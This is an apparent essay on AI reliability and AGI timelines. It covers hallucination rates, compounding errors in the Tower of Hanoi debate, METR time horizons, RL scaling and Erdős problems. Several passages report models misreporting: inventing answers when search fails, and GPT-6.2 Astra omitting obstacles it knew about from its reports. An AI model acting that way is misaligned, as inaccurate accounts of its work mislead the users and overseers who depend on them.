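Search can also fail, and a model may then invent an answer instead of reporting that it couldn't look one up. 极客公园 found in the GPT-6.2 system card that, when search failed, the models did this in 23% of cases through OpenAI's API, up from 7.58% for the previous generation. A few days later, Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, described a separate version of GPT-6.2 for everyday ChatGPT conversations as hallucinating considerably less. Both can be true because they concern different versions and situations.

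### Errors in news answers and court filings

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. Reviewers found significant problems in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, according to Particle.news' *Studies Flag Ongoing Chatbot Errors as OpenAI Publishes Mental-Health Usage Data*. Citations were missing or faulty in 31% of the answers, and the chatbots repeatedly attributed claims to reputable outlets that hadn't made them.

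The 45% includes true statements without a proper source, so it isn't a hallucination rate, though it is often quoted as one. It is still a poor result for readers, who can't easily check a claim when the source is missing. The study predates every model from 2026, so it shows how unreliable the products were once millions of people had begun to use them, not how unreliable they are now.

The typical AI error in court filings is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI. It had several hundred entries by late 2025. The total doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI or how many inventions judges miss. A growing total could reflect wider use or more suspicious judges just as easily as worse models.

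The cases show that people often fail to check, even when checking is easy. Lawyers can look up a citation in a minute or two, and they risk a fine or public embarrassment if they don't. Some test designers now treat hallucinations as disqualifying. In a test of 120 legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

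### Whether AGI requires factual reliability

Sceptics argue that unreliable output can't replace skilled work, because someone competent must check all of it. The usual reply is that people make mistakes too, and that checking work often takes much less effort than doing it.

Suppose an expert needs h hours to do a job, needs c hours to check a model's version of it, and has to do the job from scratch whenever the model's version is wrong, which happens with probability w. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the expected time is

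c + w × h

If a ten-hour job takes one hour to check and the model is wrong 20% of the time, the expert spends an average of three hours on it, a saving of 70%. If checking takes nine hours, as it might with a subtle historical argument, the average rises to eleven hours, one more than doing the job without the model.

So hallucination doesn't prevent large economic effects where work is easy to check, but it is more of an obstacle to full automation. Even if the model never erred, an expert who spent an hour checking each ten-hour job could become at most ten times as productive. In Kokotajlo's simple model, full automation of coding corresponds to a factor of 20, which would be impossible with human checking at that rate. Programmers can avoid this limit by having software run the tests, but lawyers and historians mostly can't automate their checks.

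A good professional working from memory is often wrong, but she usually knows which points are doubtful and looks them up, so whoever checks her work can concentrate on those. If a model's output presents guesses as firmly as facts, the checker has to examine everything. The model could therefore match her error rate and still take more work to supervise. The same problem applies to a model's reports about its own work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's admission that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. According to 极客公园, Astra's rate of doing so rose from about 11% to 22%.

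Capability nevertheless kept rising while hallucination persisted. According to the o3 system card, METR found that early versions of o3 succeeded half of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. This was better than other public models and better than METR had projected from earlier trends, yet o3 invented twice as many facts about people as o1. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved seven of 68 unsolved mathematics problems in a test by Epoch AI, where the previous record was three, while its hallucination rate went up. However, mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author, so these successes come from work where hallucination does least harm.

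The record therefore gives weak support to a late date for AGI. Hallucination did not disappear by itself as models improved, but the best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 13 to 44 in under a year, and Google's models show that a company can train a capable model to guess rarely. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems, and a system would hardly qualify if a human had to read every document it produced. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires better work than that of a 90th-percentile professional, who also makes mistakes, so a system that still hallucinated could meet it if its hallucinations were rarer or less serious than the professional's errors.

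## The Tower of Hanoi test and the claim that errors compound

Even a model that rarely makes mistakes may fail at long tasks, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this makes language models a dead end for long, complex work. He wants to replace them with systems built around world models, internal models of how an environment behaves. The argument became much better known in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, once it had enough disks.

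### LeCun's formula

Each token that an LLM writes becomes part of the input for the next one. LeCun assumes that each step has the same chance, e, of an error that puts the answer beyond repair. The chance that an answer of n steps is correct is then

(1 − e)^n

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time, but then argues against the formula that gives this figure.

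The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has about a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 right. The table gives the chances for other cases.

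| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Adding a few disks can therefore take success from likely to nearly impossible, even if the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

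The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects them. Correction makes the largest difference. If a model that errs on 0.1% of moves corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and its chance of solving ten disks rises from 36% to 90%. Reasoning models often go back and revise their work.

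Most tokens in ordinary writing also matter less than a move in a puzzle. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context, and proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens and the rest. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can ruin it, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the answer is correct 40% of the time. LeCun's formula, which applies the same 1% error rate to all 1,000 tokens, would give 0.004%. This reply doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, where every move is key.

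Errors aren't independent either. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a model that misreads a constraint early in a response, so that everything depending on the constraint fails together. But this clustering can make perfect answers more common. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong over many 1,000-step answers. If the errors are independent, almost every answer contains at least one, but if they all fall in 1% of the answers, the other 99% are perfect.

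A more worrying kind of dependence is that one mistake may cause others. In pretraining, a model mostly continues text that people wrote, so it gets little practice at continuing text that contains its own mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats it as a separate source of failure in long outputs. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives an example from multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, yet models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole number. They got it right more often when given the correct earlier digits.

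*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model of this, in which the failure rate at step t is

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the failure rate when there have been no earlier errors, and c measures how much earlier errors add to later ones. If q is 0.1% and c is 1%, the failure rate reaches 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The researchers did not fit these numbers to any data. This effect matters in work that allows corrections, because a model that has gone wrong becomes less likely to recover. It makes no difference in a test that demands a perfect run, since the first mistake means failure.

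### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests whose difficulty they could raise gradually without changing the rules. They also wanted to avoid published mathematics problems, which models may have seen in training. They chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, difficulty depends on the number of disks.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n checkers of each colour, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
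- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern in as few moves as possible.

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. Each model could use up to 64,000 tokens and attempted every puzzle size 25 times. A program checked each move.

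On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. This happened with five reasoning models, including two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, though at different puzzle sizes.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more and more reasoning before answering. Near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote less, although most were still far below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign of a basic limit on how well these models can use extra computing power.

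The researchers then put the solution procedure in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is surprising, because following a procedure ought to be much easier than finding one. The models probably already knew the procedure, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so including it in the prompt may have added nothing. The difficulty may lie in carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

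LeCun's formula accounts for part of this. With ten disks, Claude made its first mistake at around move 100, which suggests an error rate near 1%. At that rate, the table above gives 73% success with five disks and 8% with eight, so no special limit on reasoning is necessary to explain a steep fall. (Claude did better than that with five disks, solving them almost every time.)

But other results don't fit a constant error rate. With twelve disks, Claude failed before move 50, earlier than with ten. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it failed after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

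### Marcus and the need for symbols

That suggestion resembles an argument that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made since the 1990s. He holds that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples but are unreliable outside that range, because they don't learn rules that apply to every possible input. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which the Apple researchers cite, he describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which end in 0. Given 1111, a person would see the rule and answer 1111, but the network answers 1110 because the last digit was always 0 in training.

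Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic parts that apply explicit rules to variables, as ordinary computer programs do. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, an essay published soon after the Apple paper, he pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He thought expensive reasoning models had only a remote chance of reaching AGI if they couldn't do the same. He granted that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that AGI should be as reliable as a computer and as adaptable as a person.

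The Apple results only partly support him. The difference between River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi is what he would expect if models depend on familiar examples. But the Tower of Hanoi is a very familiar puzzle, and the versions that models fail at are unfamiliar only in that their answers are longer than the ones in the training data.

For timelines, it matters more that companies already supply the symbolic parts. A model with a code interpreter can solve the puzzle for any practical number of disks by writing a few lines of code. In a May 2026 post, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and says this vindicates neurosymbolic AI. If he is right, pure scaling deserves less credit than its supporters give it. But this is no reason to expect AGI later, since forecasts concern whole systems, which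 already include these parts.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely read reply was Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). According to its acknowledgements, the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The comment's best point is that Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. For more than three pairs, they used a boat that holds three people, but the puzzle can't be solved with that boat when there are six or more pairs.

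Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching limits on the length of their answers, and that their outputs sometimes gave this as the reason for stopping. In a small trial, he asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves, and they did so without difficulty. He concluded that Apple had tested the models' ability to write out long answers more than their ability to reason.

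The length limit explains failures only on the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full list for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. But a list for eight disks needs only about 2,600, and Claude was already failing there. A model might still have learned in training to avoid very long answers, which could also be why the amount of reasoning shrank. The program is fair evidence that a model understands the puzzle, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out a long series of steps when no program can do it instead.

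Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which mostly removes output length as an obstacle, and also had two models work on it together. The models still struggled at around eight disks, so that part of Apple's result held up. But when the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs, contradicting Apple's result for that puzzle.

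This is less impressive than it sounds, because puzzles with more than five pairs can only be solved with a boat that holds at least four people, and with such a boat a simple routine always works. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is over. A puzzle with 100 pairs takes far more moves than one with three pairs and a boat for two, but it requires much less thought. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen also said.

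### Getting through a million steps

Akshit Sinha and colleagues turned LeCun's formula around in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a model gets each step right with probability 1 − e, it has an even chance of completing

ln 2 / e ≈ 0.69/e

steps. At 99% accuracy that is 69 steps, at 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is about 6,900. On a test of single steps, going from 99.9% to 99.99% looks like almost no progress, but it lets the model do jobs ten times as long. The same formula that makes long tasks look hopeless therefore also implies that small gains in accuracy are extremely valuable.

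Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make one. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when small models were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy also fell as the run went on. Models made more mistakes after the researchers put wrong totals earlier in the conversation, and using a larger model didn't fix this.

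Reasoning models mostly avoided the problem. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn when asked for as many as possible. So errors do tend to lead to more errors, but this is not a permanent feature of language models.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason at length. Each call to the model covered one move and included only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so old mistakes couldn't accumulate in the input. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often contained errors. For each move, it kept asking the model until one answer had come up three more times than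 any other.

The mathematics is the same as for a gambler who bets until he is ahead or behind by a fixed amount. If a single vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model errs on 0.2% of votes. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 1.5%, and with a lead of three it is 99%. Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 500, so much higher reliability takes only a few more votes per move.

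This result disproves the claim that an error-prone language model can't be part of a system that performs very long tasks reliably, but it doesn't show that such systems can do most jobs. Meyerson and colleagues split up the task themselves, and every step had one correct answer that depended on very little information. Voting also works only if mistakes are fairly random. If a model misunderstands a contract in the same way each time, the wrong answer will win the vote. A software project or a legal case rarely divides into a million small questions of known form, and deciding how to divide it is much of the work.

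### Time horizons

On real work, a person or a model can often notice a mistake, run a test and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, is the best-known attempt to measure how well models do longer tasks of this kind. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

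METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR plots the model's success rate against the human time and fits an S-shaped curve. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, which is usually much less time.

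The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's early data well. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

2^(−t/h)

The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h, as in radioactive decay. The chance is 80% when t equals h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. Ord suggested that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

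Newer models fit Ord's curve less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, compared with the 0.32 that Ord's curve predicts. The next table compares Ord's curve with METR's. The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

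| Success rate | Task length if the failure rate is constant | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 was less dependable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, but it did better than predicted on very long ones. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the riskiest part is working out what to do. Ord moved to this view in 2026, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

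Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate on each of two equally common kinds of task, with a horizon of 30 minutes on one kind and 16 hours on the other. Its average success is 74% on half-hour tasks, 49% on two-hour tasks and 35% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 74% success at half an hour would give less than 1% at eight hours. The average failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each kind.

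In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task. A model with that success rate would be much more useful if users could tell in advance which tasks it can do.

If each task has its own failure rate that stays constant throughout the task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so requiring four successes should cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, found that it fell only by a factor of about 2.3 in METR's original data and 2.4 in the newer data. In Zhao's model, this implies that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But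 it could also mean that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty for a model, so that repeating a task the model can do adds little difficulty. Deciding between these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

### The latest horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons beyond that point. On the enlarged set, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

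Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few unsolved to determine where it fails. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Measurement problems may therefore explain part of the recent acceleration.

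Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard either, which weakens the idea that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

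Another problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR itself acknowledges, including that few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for a single mistake. The lack of penalties matters for LeCun's argument, because tasks in which most mistakes are harmless will make compounding errors look less serious than they are in work such as moving money or running a live server.

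METR addressed part of this in November 2026, when it reported a new round of tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

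Figures from inside OpenAI give a better idea of ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded slightly less than half of the time on tasks of two to four hours, although METR's tests in the spring had put the best models' time horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam, who bases his criticism of benchmark trends on such data, argues that the gap is widening. But the success rates rose quickly in seven months, and they fall more slowly with task length than compounding errors would suggest. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% should drop to about 21%, but OpenAI estimates 35%. Success also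 varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

Marcus objects that a horizon at 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR's numbers give a rough estimate of how much this matters for dates. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about one-eleventh of its 50% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If both grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon reaches any given length ten months after the 50% horizon at the recent pace, and 22 months after it at the long-run pace. For 99% success, the curve implies a difference of about 11 doublings, or a delay of just under three years at the recent pace and six years at the long-run pace.

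An 80% standard would therefore delay a short timeline without ruling it out, but a 99% standard could push it beyond five years. The delay could be longer, because the gap between the two published horizons has grown since early 2025, when it was four- to sixfold. It could be much shorter in software, where a company can test each attempt and retry the failures.

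## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new

A kind of reinforcement learning (RL) that tests a model's attempts automatically and trains it on the results turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. The case for short timelines assumes that this training will keep producing gains. Some researchers object that it teaches a model nothing new. They argue that RL only makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, so pretraining still limits what the model can do.

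### Training on right and wrong answers

The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs problems that a program can grade. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight.
2. A program gives an attempt 1 point if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the reasoning.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
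4. The software adjusts the parameters to make every token of the above-average attempts more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely.
5. The updated model writes new attempts, and the next round begins.

If all eight attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 85% of the time if the model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, and 99% of the time if it has a 0.1% chance. When the model cannot solve a problem at all, training has no successes to reinforce, although practice on other problems may eventually bring it within reach.

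### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the objection by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

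1 − (1 − p)^k

The researchers compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on six problem sets, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students. They ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

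Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem, while its RL-trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60% |

The base model has solved more problems than the RL-trained model from the 46th attempt onward. RL has made the model thirty times as likely to be right on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve 40% of the problems. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one, so making some approaches more likely makes others less likely, including unusual ones that a different problem may need.

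Real models showed a milder version of this. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version could solve. The base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions too, though that check covered only two problems.

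Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend what a base model could do. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This shows that the small model could still learn, but not where DeepSeek-R1's ability came from. R1 learned to reason through RL applied to a much larger base model.

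Even if the base model sets a firm limit on what RL can achieve, current RL-trained models perform far below it. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that the trained models all scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256. Closing that gap would be a large improvement, especially in work where nobody can check 256 answers to find the right one.

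### Lucky answers and longer training

Some of the base models' success when given many attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, with another language model grading the reasoning, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems at up to 1,024 attempts.

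But luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered, and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming showed the same crossover, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Its single-attempt score rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks where the original failed however many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew least where the original was already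 strong, and it shrank on some mathematics sets, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL may therefore mostly sharpen skills that pretraining covered well and add more where pretraining covered little.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, by using a curriculum to control the order of the training problems. RL reinforces successful attempts, so a model learns little from problems it almost never solves. If training on easier problems raises its chance of solving a hard one from practically zero to a few per cent, some of its attempts will succeed and can be reinforced.

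The distinction between "more often" and "new" also breaks down on long problems. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct choices in a row, and a base model makes each one with a probability of 10%. Its chance of finishing the proof is one in 10^20, which is too small for any amount of computing power to overcome. If RL raises each probability to 90%, the chance becomes 12%. RL has only made each correct choice more likely, yet the model can now write a proof that the base model would never have produced in practice. Yue and colleagues accept that an astronomical number of random attempts would solve anything, and they limit their claim to numbers of attempts that are practical to run. Their test problems were short enough for a few hundred attempts to be informative, but a research project is much longer.

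### The cost of scaling RL

Even if RL adds abilities, it may take too much compute to improve models much further. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a right-or-wrong grade, which contains at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how much computing power RL training needs to improve performance. He found that a performance gain that takes 100 times as much computing power at answer time takes about 10,000 times as much in RL training, or twice as many orders of magnitude.

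Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers have estimated that such a step improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used to answer a question. Doubling the orders of magnitude, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL compute, the figure Ord reaches in *How well does RL scale*, an online version of the essay. He argues that companies could afford the early increases because they started from a very low base, and that most later gains will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

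Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years and a millionfold increase takes 8.6. If RL already used a large share of the training budget and nothing else improved, the next gain as large as a GPT generation would therefore come too late for a short timeline.

Both conditions are doubtful. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that the data on RL scaling are limited. The limited data matter because the estimate is sensitive to the slope. If RL needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as answer-time computing, instead of twice as many, the millionfold figure would drop to about 32,000. Ord's argument is a good reason not to expect the rapid early gains from RL to continue through spending alone. It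 is a weaker reason to expect progress to stop, since companies can also improve the training method, the base model and the problems.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

If RL-trained models could only repeat familiar solutions, they should fail on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 such problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August 2026 because he considered them significant and difficult.

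A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different harnesses, and its total rose to five:

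| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the five problems every time, so those solutions didn't depend on getting lucky over a huge number of attempts. The other three look more like the results of a search. Solving all five cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

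Astra made too few attempts at the remaining problems to show whether they are beyond its ability or need a longer search. It made 172 unsuccessful attempts, mostly between two and five on each problem. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been 97%, so its typical chance was probably lower than that. But even with a 1% chance per attempt, it would solve a problem 92% of the time within 256 attempts, which would cost up to $77,000 per problem at $300 per attempt.

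GPT-6.2 Astra later scored seven, but that score may not be comparable with earlier ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's October release. A newer model's score is comparable only if its training data ended before those solutions appeared.

### What outsiders have verified since October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to get them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is a modest amount of computing power for an open problem, though the average may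 leave out failed attempts.

The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also asks OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how the model's success varies with the kind of problem.

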